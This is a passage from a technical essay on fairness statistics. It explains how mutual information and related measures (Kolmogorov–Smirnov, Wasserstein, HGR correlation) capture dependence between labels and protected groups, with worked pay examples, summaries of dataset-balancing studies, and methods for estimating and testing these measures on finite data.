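Even where reweighing helps, the weights apply only during training. Each high-income woman in the training data counts as more than two people, which also makes the schooling and occupations typical of high earners more common among women. The people the model later assesses are unweighted, so those features are again less common among women than among men. The gap in predictions can therefore narrow without disappearing.

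### Balanced photographs and biased models

Discarding records until each label is equally common in every group also reduces the mutual information to zero. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this on photographs from COCO, which are labelled by the objects shown, and imSitu, which are labelled by what the people are doing.

They measured dependence by what they call leakage, the accuracy with which a second model can guess a person's gender from the labels or from the first model's outputs. They used equal numbers of men and women, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. An inaccurate model would normally leak less than the true labels, because random errors blur the connection with gender. The researchers therefore added random errors to the labels until these were as inaccurate as the model, and compared the model with these noisy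 labels:

| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | From noisy labels | From model outputs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, but gender was almost as easy to guess from the imSitu model's outputs as before. Those guesses were correct 74.8% of the time, which requires the outputs to carry at least 0.19 bits of information about gender. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.005 bits for the balanced labels.

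Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on unlabelled details. In their example, a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking scenes. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the other photographs, the model will predict "cooking" more often for women. Without labels for children, researchers cannot balance how often they appear with men and women.

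The comparison probably overstates how much bias the models added. The second model was given the labels as yes or no, but the first model's outputs as continuous scores for every possible label. These scores can contain much more information about a photograph than the final predictions do. A developer who uses only the final predictions may therefore pass on less information about gender than these figures suggest.

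Wang and colleagues had more success with an adversary like the one Zhao and Gordon used on Adult. It reduced the excess leakage by 53% to 67% but lowered performance by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

Balancing worked better in the 2022 AffectNet study by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, who measured differences in recall, not leakage. They trained VGG11, an older type of network, ten times on each dataset. Their measure of disparity takes the recall of the best-recognised group for each emotion, works out how far the other groups fall short of it in relative terms, and averages over the emotions:

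| Training data | Photographs | Gender disparity | Race disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 283,901 | 0.133 | 0.268 |
| Random sample | 102,204 | 0.157 | 0.289 |
| Balanced by gender | 117,790 | 0.091 | 0.273 |
| Men only | 117,790 | 0.185 | 0.277 |
| Women only | 117,790 | 0.242 | 0.315 |
| Random sample | 36,907 | 0.144 | 0.284 |
| Balanced by race | 32,452 | 0.177 | 0.297 |

Balancing by gender reduced the gender disparity by about 40% compared with a random sample of similar size, and brought it below that of the full dataset. Balancing by race did not reduce the race disparity. One reason may be that emotion and race were only weakly associated in the dataset to begin with. Their normalised mutual information was 0.002, a quarter of the figure for gender. The researchers also suggest that photograph quality may differ between racial groups. FairFace's errors could also contribute,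 because a dataset balanced using its predicted labels may not actually be balanced.

The amount of training data also affected disparity. A random 1% sample of AffectNet has roughly the same label–group dependence as the full dataset, but training on it gave a gender disparity of 0.264, twice that from training on the full dataset. Measures based only on the proportions in a dataset cannot predict this difference.

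Balancing a dataset by one attribute can also increase bias in another. On FER+, a smaller set of face photographs, balancing by race raised the normalised mutual information between emotion and gender from 0.007 to 0.013. Analysts who balance one attribute should therefore measure the others again.

### Adding artificial records

Kokhlikyan and colleagues reduced label–group dependence by adding records. They copied each person's protected attributes, replaced all the other features with a value that means "missing", and assigned a label at random. A network trained on the combined data learns that sex and race by themselves predict nothing. On Adult, this reduced the mutual information between sex and income from 0.044 to 0.011, and between race and income from 0.010 to 0.001. (The paper doesn't state the unit.)

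They then compared networks trained with and without the added records, measuring the largest gap between any two combinations of sex and race. "Hidden" means that the researchers masked sex and race when they tested the network:

| Model for Adult | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Original, sex and race hidden | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
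| With added records | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The added records halved the gap in true positive rates (the share of high earners whom the model identifies). They reduced the mutual information between sex and income by three quarters, but the gap in predicted rates by only a fifth. Hiding the two columns reduced that gap just as much. The artificial records only diluted the overall measure, because the original records were still in the training data, with all their links between income, occupation and sex.

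The method did better on records of US law students, where the label was passing the bar exam. The gap in predicted rates fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Hiding only sex and race reduced it to 0.15. The researchers also tried upsampling, which repeats records from small groups. The original model correctly identified 96% of the white men who passed and 77% of the Black women who did. Upsampling changed these figures to 88% and 82%, so more than half of the reduction in the gap between the two groups came from worse results for white men. With the artificial records, the figures were 94% and 90%.

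## Continuous targets: what the measures mean and where they fail

The labels so far have had a few classes, such as "high" and "low" income. Many models instead predict an amount, such as a salary, an insurance premium or a credit limit, which is called regression. The label is then continuous, meaning it can take any value within a range. Mutual information still works for such labels, but entropy loses its usual meaning, and neither measures how much money is at stake.

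### Differential entropy

A continuous variable has a density f(y), and the area under the density between two values is the probability of landing between them. Differential entropy uses this density in place of probabilities, and an integral in place of a sum:

h(Y) = −∫ f(y) log₂ f(y) dy.

If pay is spread evenly over a range, the density is one divided by the width of the range, and the differential entropy is log₂(width). Suppose women's monthly pay at a firm is spread evenly between 2,000 and 4,000 euros. The width is 2,000, so the differential entropy is 10.97 bits. The same pay measured in thousands of euros has a width of 2 and a differential entropy of 1 bit. Measured in tens of thousands, it has a width of 0.2 and a differential entropy of −2.32 bits.

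In general, multiplying every value by a positive number c adds log₂ c:

h(cY) = h(Y) + log₂ c.

The unit matters because an exact amount with unlimited decimals has infinite ordinary entropy. Pay rounded to steps of width Δ has a finite entropy of about h(Y) − log₂ Δ, which grows without limit as the steps shrink. Differential entropy, h(Y), leaves out the second term, so it measures uncertainty relative to a step of one unit. The figure of 10.97 bits is the entropy of the women's pay rounded to the nearest euro. The figure of −2.32 bits means that their pay is less uncertain than an amount spread evenly over 10,000 euros.

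The conditional version, h(Y|A), averages the differential entropies of the groups and has the same defect, so its value alone does not measure how much uncertainty about Y remains once the group is known.

### Why mutual information survives

Suppose the firm has equally many men, and their pay is spread evenly between 3,000 and 5,000 euros. The mutual information between pay and sex is h(Y) − h(Y|A):

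| Unit of pay | h(Y) | h(Y\|A) | I(Y;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18.11 | 17.61 | 0.50 |
| Euros | 11.47 | 10.97 | 0.50 |
| Thousands of euros | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tens of thousands of euros | −1.82 | −2.32 | 0.50 |

A change of unit adds the same amount to both entropies, so it cancels in the difference. Half the staff earn less than 3,000 or more than 4,000 euros, and their sex can be inferred with certainty from their pay, which gives 1 bit of information. Pay gives no information about the sex of the other half, so the average is 0.5 bits.

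Dividing by h(Y), however, no longer gives the share of uncertainty that the group removes, because the result depends on the unit. It would be 4% in euros, 33% in thousands of euros and −27% in tens of thousands of euros. Dividing by H(A) still works, because sex is discrete and has an ordinary entropy.

For the same reason, I(Y;A) still cannot exceed H(A) when the groups are discrete, which makes 1 bit the maximum for two equal groups. But there is no maximum if the protected attribute is continuous too, like exact age. When pay and age are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the mutual information is

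I(Y;A) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

If age and pay are jointly normal, their mutual information is 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9, 2.8 bits at 0.99 and 4.5 bits at 0.999. If a seniority scale set pay exactly by age, the mutual information would be infinite. Real records round both pay and age, so the measured value would be finite, but it would depend on how coarsely they were rounded.

### Equal information, unequal sums of money

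Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one rescaling of pay, because anyone who knows the new value can work out the old one. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) used US census incomes from 104 to 1,423,000 dollars as a regression target and took their logarithm to make the model's errors more even. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the mutual information between income and sex.

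A gap in averages can change direction when the target is put on a logarithmic scale. If every woman earns 3,000 euros, while half the men earn 1,000 and half earn 6,000, men earn 500 euros more on average, but the average of their log earnings is lower.

The drawback is that mutual information doesn't measure the size of a pay gap in euros. Suppose the annual pay of a company's trainees has a standard deviation of 1,000 euros within each sex, and men earn 100 euros more on average. Among its executives, the standard deviation is 100,000 euros and the gap is 10,000. If pay is normally distributed within each sex and the proportion of men is the same in both groups, the mutual information between sex and pay is identical for trainees and executives.

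It depends only on δ, the gap in means divided by the standard deviation within each group, which is 0.1 in both cases. With equal groups, each group's mean is δ/2 standard deviations from the overall mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are ε standard deviations apart, is ε²/2 nats. When δ is small, the overall distribution is nearly normal as well, so

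I(Y;A) ≈ (δ/2)² / 2 = δ²/8 nats.

For the trainees and the executives, this is 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits. The approximation is slightly too high for larger gaps. At δ = 1, it gives 0.125 nats, while the exact value is about 0.11. With group shares p and 1 − p, the approximation becomes p(1−p)δ²/2. This is the earlier formula for yes-or-no labels, since √(q(1−q)) is the standard deviation of a label coded as 0 and 1.

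An analyst can reverse the approximation to get δ ≈ √(8I), but must then multiply δ by the standard deviation to get a gap in euros. Readers cannot calculate that gap from a report that gives only the mutual information.

Mutual information also stops rising once the groups' pay ranges no longer overlap. If every man earns more than every woman and the groups are the same size, mutual information is 1 bit, whether the ranges are one euro or 10,000 euros apart. Žliobaitė argues that discrimination is possible only when a target is "polar", meaning that some outcomes are better than others. Pay is polar, but mutual information does not depend on the order of the amounts or the distances between them.

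### A limit on the gap in mean pay

Mutual information does limit the gap in means if very high pay is rare enough. The usual condition is that pay is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number γ,

E[exp(γ(Y − mean))] ≤ exp(γ²σ²/2).

If all pay lies between two fixed limits, σ is at most half the distance between them.

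*Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) gives a short proof of the inequality needed here. Let Q be a sub-Gaussian distribution and P another distribution whose mean differs from Q's by g. A standard formula for Kullback–Leibler divergence implies that, for every γ,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ γg − γ²σ²/2.

The right side is largest when γ = g/σ², which gives KL(P‖Q) ≥ g²/(2σ²).

To apply this to a dataset, let Q be the pay of everyone and P the pay of one group. If d is the gap in mean pay, the two groups' means differ from the overall mean by (1−p)d and pd. Averaging over the groups, as with Pinsker's inequality, gives I ≥ p(1−p)d²/(2σ²), and therefore

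d ≤ σ √( 2I / (p(1−p)) ), with I in nats.

Suppose a firm's monthly pay scale runs from 2,000 to 6,000 euros, so σ is at most 2,000. With two groups of equal size and 0.01 bits of mutual information, the gap in mean pay is at most 471 euros, and it may be much smaller. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) uses a similar argument to limit the bias from choosing which results to report after looking at the data, and notes that these limits are exact in some settings but loose in others.

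### Heavy tails

The limit is of little use when a few people receive enormous sums. Suppose a company has equally many men and women with the same distribution of ordinary pay. Each man also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of receiving 100 million euros, while no woman can receive it. The gap in mean pay is

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 euros.

Only 0.05% of the staff receive the payout. Learning that someone received it reveals that he is a man, which is 1 bit of information, while learning that someone did not receive it reveals almost nothing. The mutual information is therefore about 0.0005 bits, less than a third of the figure for the trainees, whose gap is 100 euros.

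The formula for the limit still holds, but with pay ranging up to 100 million euros it allows a gap of 2.6 million. Changing the example to a one-in-a-million chance of 100 billion euros produces the same gap in means with a thousandth of the mutual information. Without a restriction on the tails, any positive amount of mutual information, however small, allows a large gap in mean pay.

Low mutual information still limits differences in rates. By Pinsker's inequality, the shares of men and women who earn more than any chosen amount can differ by at most √(I/(2p(1−p))). For the company with the payout, this limit is 0.026, and the actual difference is never more than 0.001. Low mutual information therefore guarantees that men and women are about equally likely to earn more than 3,000 or 30,000 euros, but not that their average pay is similar.

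The women have lost access to a payout worth 100,000 euros each on average, and the figure of 0.0005 bits does not reflect that loss. This is true even though the average could be called misleading, because 999 men in 1,000 are paid like the women.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines a related problem in training language models. Developers often limit a model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its original version, partly to stop it from exploiting errors in the training reward. The paper shows that this limit may not work when the errors are heavy-tailed, because rare, enormous errors can dominate the average reward.

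### Dividing pay into bins

The simplest way to calculate mutual information for a continuous label is to divide the label into bins and use the formula for classes. Binning can't increase the true mutual information, but it can reduce it to zero.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, some of which give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) describe two versions of the rules for such scores in *Local Law 144*. The first draft compared the groups' mean scores. The revised version compared the share of each group that scores above the overall median, which amounts to sorting the scores into two bins.

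They show that both versions can miss large differences. In one of their examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same mean of 50 but different spreads. With standard deviations of 5 and 15, the groups compare as follows:

| Candidates who pass | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 45 | 84% | 63% |
| Above 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 65 | 0.1% | 16% |

In this example, two groups of the same size have the same mean score and the same share of members above the median, but one group's scores are more spread out. A low cut-off favours the group with the narrower spread, and a high cut-off favours the other. The mutual information between score and group is 0.27 bits for the full scores, but zero when the scores are split into two bins at the median.

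Filippi and colleagues also studied a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 with ten different models. The company used a cut-off of 50. The researchers compared the results at that cut-off and at the median for each model, once for gender and once for ethnicity, which gave 20 cases. In four of them, at least one group passed the four-fifths rule at one cut-off and failed it at the other. With one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at 50. With another, Asian candidates narrowly failed at the median but passed at 50, with a ratio of 0.91.

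If the cut-off is known, Filippi and colleagues recommend testing the decisions it produces. If it is unknown, they suggest averaging the impact ratio over all cut-offs or calculating the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80.

Using many bins causes the opposite problem. If every bin contains one person, the bin determines that person's sex, so the calculated mutual information equals H(A) even if pay and sex are unrelated. Even with 100 bins for 1,000 people, half of them women, the calculated value would average about 0.07 bits if pay and sex were unrelated, twice the figure for the Adult table.

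The measured bias also depends on where the bin edges fall. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) measured how far the demographic mix within income bins deviates from the overall mix. With standard bins, the largest deviation was 9.63% by race and 25.14% by sex. An algorithm that moved the edges to make the bins more alike reduced these figures to 8.00% and 21.08%, but made the bins much less equal in size. Such bins may be useful as model inputs, but they are unsuitable for measuring bias in a label because the algorithm places the edges where they hide the most dependence.

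### How the income cut-off changes the verdict

The label in the Adult dataset is income, a continuous variable, split into two bins at 50,000 dollars. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to a 1994 US census survey and built a closely matching dataset of 49,531 people with their actual incomes. The median US income that year was 26,000 dollars. The 50,000-dollar cut-off was at the 76th percentile overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

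Almost all women and Black people in the dataset therefore have the Low label, which makes their labels easy to predict. A logistic regression predicted the correct label for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Ding and colleagues call this atypical, because models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

They then moved the cut-off between 6,000 and 70,000 dollars and trained a new model each time. The gaps in predicted rates and in true positive rates changed substantially, as did the accuracy lost by removing them. Equalising the predicted rates reduced accuracy much more when the cut-off was near 25,000 dollars than when it was near 50,000. They conclude that the usual cut-off often understates the problem. *FETA* (2022), which presents methods for training fairer neural networks, used 30,000 dollars instead because it interpreted their results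 as showing that unfairness was most severe there.

A simple model shows why the cut-off has such an effect on the labels. Suppose there are equally many men and women, the logarithm of pay is normally distributed in each sex, and the men's mean is half a standard deviation higher. The cut-offs below are in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means:

| Cut-off | Men above | Women above | Rate gap | Impact ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
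|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 89% | 77% | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.019 |
| Midpoint | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.028 |
| 1 above | 23% | 11% | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.019 |
| 2 above | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The underlying pay is the same in every row. The rate gap and the mutual information are highest at the midpoint, while the impact ratio falls steadily as the cut-off rises, so only the lowest cut-off passes the four-fifths rule. Without any cut-off, the mutual information is 0.044 bits, so even the best choice of two bins loses about a third of it.

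### Alternative measures on three payrolls

Several other measures use the amounts directly. The three invented workplaces below each have ten women and ten men in three pay grades. Monthly pay is 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 euros, except that the top grade at the bank pays 40,000:

| Workplace | Women in low, middle and top grade | Men in low, middle and top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 4, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 4 |
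| Bank | 4, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Theatre | 2, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 4 |

The measures give these results:

| Measure | Shop | Bank | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (euros) | 400 | 7,600 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance (euros) | 400 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.125 |

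Mutual information is highest for the theatre, where men and women earn the same on average, and it doesn't distinguish the bank from the shop.

The mean difference shows the size of the gap in euros and which group is paid less, which is what most people want to know. But it is zero for the theatre, where men are more likely than women to be in both the lowest and the highest grade. A few very large salaries can also dominate it.

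The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen man earns more than a randomly chosen woman, counting a tie as half. Calders and colleagues used it in 2013 to measure discrimination in numerical outcomes, according to Žliobaitė's survey. For a yes-or-no label it equals 0.5 + d/2, where d is the rate gap, so the Adult gap of 0.19 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. The AUC reflects the order of the amounts and the direction of the gap, but not the distances between amounts. As a result, one huge salary barely affects it, and the bank scores no worse than the shop. It also does not detect the difference in spread at the theatre.

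The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest rate gap that any cut-off could produce:

KS = max over z of | P(Y ≤ z | A = man) − P(Y ≤ z | A = woman) |.

Analysts who use this distance don't have to choose a cut-off, and they can read the result as a familiar difference in percentage points. At the shop, 40% of women but only 20% of men are in the lowest grade, so the distance is 0.20. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) uses this distance to define approximate equality between groups, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) requires it to be zero. However, it describes only the cut-off where the groups differ most. It doesn't show which group is lower or how large the gap is in euros, and it is the same for all three workplaces.

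The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in pay that would give one group the same distribution as the other. At the shop, two women would have to move from the low grade to the middle and two from the middle to the top, a total change of 4,000 euros, or 400 per woman. At the theatre, two women in the middle grade would have to move down and two up, which also comes to 400 euros per woman. The distance is in euros, like the mean difference, but it also detects differences in spread. It doesn't show which group is behind, however, and the top grade accounts for nearly all of the bank's distance of 7,600 euros.

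The last alternative is the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation:

HGR(Y,A) = max over f and g of the correlation between f(Y) and g(A),

where f and g can be any functions with a finite, non-zero variance. It is zero only if the variables are independent, like mutual information, and it never exceeds 1. This is an advantage for a continuous protected attribute such as age, for which mutual information can be infinite. With two groups, HGR correlation equals Cramér's V, so it offers little that is new, and it too ignores the euros.

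A rare event can also push the HGR correlation to its maximum. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is over 65, and only these employees receive a bonus that puts their pay above everyone else's. Even if pay and age are unrelated among all other staff, the HGR correlation is 1, because being over 65 always coincides with receiving the bonus. The mutual information from this rule is only 0.011 bits.

HGR correlation is also hard to calculate. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, point out that nobody can search all possible functions, and that flexible functions fit random noise in a sample. In any dataset where no two people earn exactly the same, some function converts each man's pay to 1 and each woman's to 0, which gives a perfect correlation. They allow only polynomials. Raising the degree never lowers the measured correlation, and on three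 public datasets a degree of about 3 captured nearly all of it.

*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) raises a different objection, which also applies to mutual information. A single number for the dependence between pay and age doesn't show whether younger or older people are paid less. The paper considers this a problem for complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which it describes as protecting specific groups.

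### What fair regression should equalise

The choice of measure also determines what developers require of a model that predicts amounts. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) adopts the strictest version of the independence criterion, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. When predictions meet this requirement, the mutual information between prediction and group is zero, as are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances between the groups' prediction distributions.

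Several papers from 2026 argue that this is often too much. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, give the example of salary recommendations that should be equal on average across demographic groups but needn't have the same spread. A method that pushes mutual information towards zero may sacrifice accuracy to equalise the spread as well, even when the averages are already equal. They instead penalise the variance of the groups' average predictions:

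DPVar = Var( E[Ŷ | A] ).

For two groups, DPVar equals p(1−p)d², where p is one group's share of the data and d is the gap between the groups' average predictions. A continuous attribute such as age has no groups to average over, so a second model is trained to predict the first model's output from the attribute. Petrulionyte and colleagues tested this method on 21 partly artificial datasets and on US crime records with ten continuous demographic attributes. It balanced accuracy and equality of averages at least about as well as existing methods. A model that reproduced the theatre's payroll would have a DPVar of zero, which is acceptable only if the difference in spread doesn't matter.

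Other researchers require equality only at certain amounts. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, let a developer choose a few cut-offs and fix the share of each group below them. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, equalise only the tails of the distribution. Equalising the tails would suit an employer concerned about women's access to the highest salaries, where mutual information is least sensitive.

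A similar argument applies to changing the training data. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) uses HGR correlation to measure how strongly the altered features and labels depend on the protected attribute. It warns that removing this dependence from the data can destroy more useful information than is necessary to make a model fair.

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, object to the independence criterion itself, because even a perfectly accurate model violates it when the true amounts differ between groups. They aim for separation instead and measure violations by the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ;A|Y), which they extend to continuous protected attributes. To reduce violations, they adapt reweighing to continuous labels. Reweighing normally relies on counts of people with each combination of label and attribute, but an exact amount may occur only once, so they instead estimate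 how densely records cluster around each combination.

On records of law students, with grades as the label and race as the protected attribute, one version of the method reduced the violation from 0.056 to 0.014 without reducing accuracy. On the crime records, where the protected attribute was a continuous measure of a community's racial make-up, the violation fell from 0.205 to 0.011, but the share of variation in crime rates that the model explained also fell, from 63% to 53%.

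However, their measure for continuous attributes can miss a curved relationship, such as predictions that are too low for both the youngest and the oldest people. This is because it relies on two straight-line models that predict the attribute, one of which uses more information than the other. It also assumes normally distributed errors, so the estimate reduces to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' typical errors.

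Other ways of estimating the densities can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, ranked 22 regression models by a measure that compares the density of predictions in two groups. They estimated this measure first with ordinary logistic regression and then with a version that allows curved relationships. On three datasets, the two rankings for independence had correlations of only 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13, so the model that looked fairest by one method could look among the least fair by the other.

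## Estimating the measures from finite and incomplete records

Most calculations so far use observed shares in place of true probabilities, which gives a plug-in estimate. For mutual information, this estimate is too high on average, because even unrelated columns almost never appear exactly independent in a finite dataset.

### Dependence that arises by chance

Even if label and group are unrelated in the population, a sample will contain slightly more of some combinations than independence predicts and slightly fewer of others. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the resulting errors in its estimate don't cancel out over repeated samples.

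The size of the bias follows from the bias in estimated entropy. If someone tosses a fair coin twice, the observed entropy is 0 bits when the tosses agree and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the observed entropy averages 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. In a larger sample of N records, the plug-in entropy of a variable with k outcomes is too low by about (k−1)/(2N) nats on average.

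Mutual information equals H(Y) + H(A) − H(Y,A). The joint entropy has the most outcomes and so falls short by the most, and it enters with a minus sign. With |Y| classes and |A| groups, mutual information is therefore too high by about

[ (|Y||A| − 1) − (|Y| − 1) − (|A| − 1) ] / (2N) = (|Y| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2N) nats.

For the Adult table of 900 people, the bias is 1/1,800 nats, or 0.0008 bits, which is negligible next to the 0.035 bits of mutual information between sex and income. For 1,000 face photographs sorted into seven emotion labels and nine age groups, the bias is 6 × 8 / 2,000 = 0.024 nats, or 0.035 bits. Chance alone therefore produces as much mutual information in the photographs as the real dependence does in Adult.

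The Miller–Madow correction adds the missing amount back to each entropy, counting only the outcomes that occur in the data. For Adult, the steps are:

1. Add 1/1,800 nats (0.0008 bits) to H(Y) and the same to H(A), since each has two outcomes.
2. Add 3/1,800 nats (0.0024 bits) to H(Y,A), which has four.
3. Recalculate H(Y) + H(A) − H(Y,A), which falls from 0.0353 to 0.0345 bits.

The correction removes the average bias but not the random variation between samples, so a corrected value can still be well above zero by chance, or slightly below zero.

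### Testing for chance

The G-test checks whether a dependence is larger than luck would plausibly produce. Its statistic is mutual information multiplied by twice the number of records:

G = 2N × I(Y;A), with I in nats.

If label and group are independent and the cells aren't too small, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|Y|−1)(|A|−1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and dividing that mean by 2N gives the bias formula again.

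For Adult, G is 1,800 × 0.0245, or 44. With one degree of freedom, G exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation. For the photographs, 0.035 bits gives a G of about 48, which is below the 5% threshold of 65 for 48 degrees of freedom. Ruling out chance at that level would require at least 0.047 bits.

The same arithmetic gives a G of 19 for Berkeley's department A. For the other five departments, G totals 2.7, while chance alone would give an average total of 5.

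The test checks whether a dependence exists but doesn't measure how much it matters, so even tiny differences can be statistically significant in a large dataset. With the 32,561 records of the fuller Adult file, a gap of about one percentage point between the rates for men and women would be significant.

A permutation test does the same job without the chi-squared approximation, which makes it safer when some cells are nearly empty:

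1. Calculate the mutual information of the real data.
2. Shuffle the protected attribute across the rows. Every total stays the same, but any link with the label disappears.
3. Calculate the mutual information again, and repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that reach the real value, add 1, and divide by 1,000. If 12 shuffles reach it, the p-value is 0.013.

The average over the shuffles also estimates the bias due to finite sample size, and an analyst can subtract it from the value computed on the unshuffled data. To test conditional mutual information, the analyst shuffles only among people with the same value of X.

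Both tests assume that the rows are independent, and image collections often break this assumption. Oulu-CASIA, one of the datasets that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared, has 66,000 images of only 80 people. A test that treats each image as a separate person would greatly overstate the evidence. Shuffling the attribute between people, instead of between images, avoids this.

### Whether to correct a training set

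Dominguez-Catena and colleagues chose not to correct their measures for sample size. Developers usually train a model on one fixed dataset, so the researchers treat that dataset as a complete population. They argue that its properties matter more than those of the population it came from, and that a correction could hide bias in small datasets. They make an exception for software that generates datasets of varying size on demand.

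The argument is sound for predicting what a model may learn, since a model can learn a chance association as readily as a real one. It doesn't hold for claims about an employer or a population. It is also weaker for comparing datasets. The datasets being compared differed greatly in size, and with uncorrected scores a small dataset can rank as more biased simply because it is small.

Normalising doesn't solve the problem. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, chance gives an average of 0.035 bits for nine age groups but only 0.004 for two sexes. Dividing both by the label's entropy leaves age eight times as high. Cramér's V has the same fault. Chance alone would give a V of about 0.09 for age, and by the thresholds that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite, which are lower for larger tables, this counts as a medium bias. One remedy is to subtract the chance value from both parts of the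 fraction:

adjusted score = (I − I_chance) / (H(Y) − I_chance).

The adjusted score averages about zero for unrelated columns, however many groups there are.

### Fairness overfitting

Chance also affects models trained to be fair. A penalty on the rate gap uses the training records, so a flexible model can satisfy it by fitting chance patterns in them. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested this with neural networks on COMPAS, using gender as the protected attribute. The gap was wider on new people than on the training records, especially when records were few. Some fairness penalties increased this difference, in some cases to double that under ordinary training.

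They also proved upper limits on the average discrepancy. One limit rises with the mutual information between the trained model and its training records, which measures how much the model has memorised. It also rises when the groups are unequal in size. This led them to draw half of each training batch from each gender. The table shows the gap on new people:

| Fairness method | 250 records | 250, balanced | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced |
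|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP (penalises the gap) | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC (penalises another dependence measure) | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

The tenfold improvement that Laakom and colleagues describe occurs only for DiffDP and HSIC with many records. For Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover, the improvement is 7% at 2,500 records. Overfitting is worst in small datasets, but balancing helped DiffDP and HSIC most in large ones, so balancing may work mainly by making the penalty more effective during training.

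### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Exact pay amounts are also difficult to estimate from because an amount may occur only once. Grouping amounts into bins can hide dependence or make it appear where there is none. Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins by measuring how dense the data are around each person.

Ross published a version in 2014 for one continuous and one discrete variable, such as pay and sex. For each person, it works as follows:

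1. Find the person's k-th nearest neighbour in pay among people of the same sex, with k often set to 3.
2. Count everyone of either sex whose pay is at least as close. Call this number m.
3. Compare m with the number expected if pay and sex were unrelated.

With N people, N_a of them in the person's group, the contribution is roughly

ln [ k N / (N_a m) ] nats.

Suppose a firm has 500 women and 500 men, and the third-nearest woman to a given woman is 40 euros away. If pay and sex were unrelated, about six people would be within 40 euros. If there are six, the contribution is zero. If there are only the three women, it is ln 2, or 1 bit. The estimate is the average over all staff. (The actual formula replaces the logarithm with the digamma function, which is close to it but corrects for small counts.)

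Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's earlier method (2004) handles two continuous variables, such as pay and age. For each person, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in pay and age together, then counts how many people are within that distance in pay alone and in age alone. If the variables are strongly related, people with similar pay also have similar ages, so both counts are small.

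A larger k makes the estimates steadier but hides fine detail. Rounded pay figures also cause problems because they put many people at a distance of zero from their neighbours, so analysts often add a tiny random amount to each value to break the ties.

*Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that most classical estimators work reasonably well with few variables but that nearest-neighbour methods struggle with many. Mutual information is therefore easy to estimate between one label and one protected attribute, but measuring how much a photograph reveals about race is harder because a photograph contains many variables.

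### Estimates from classifiers

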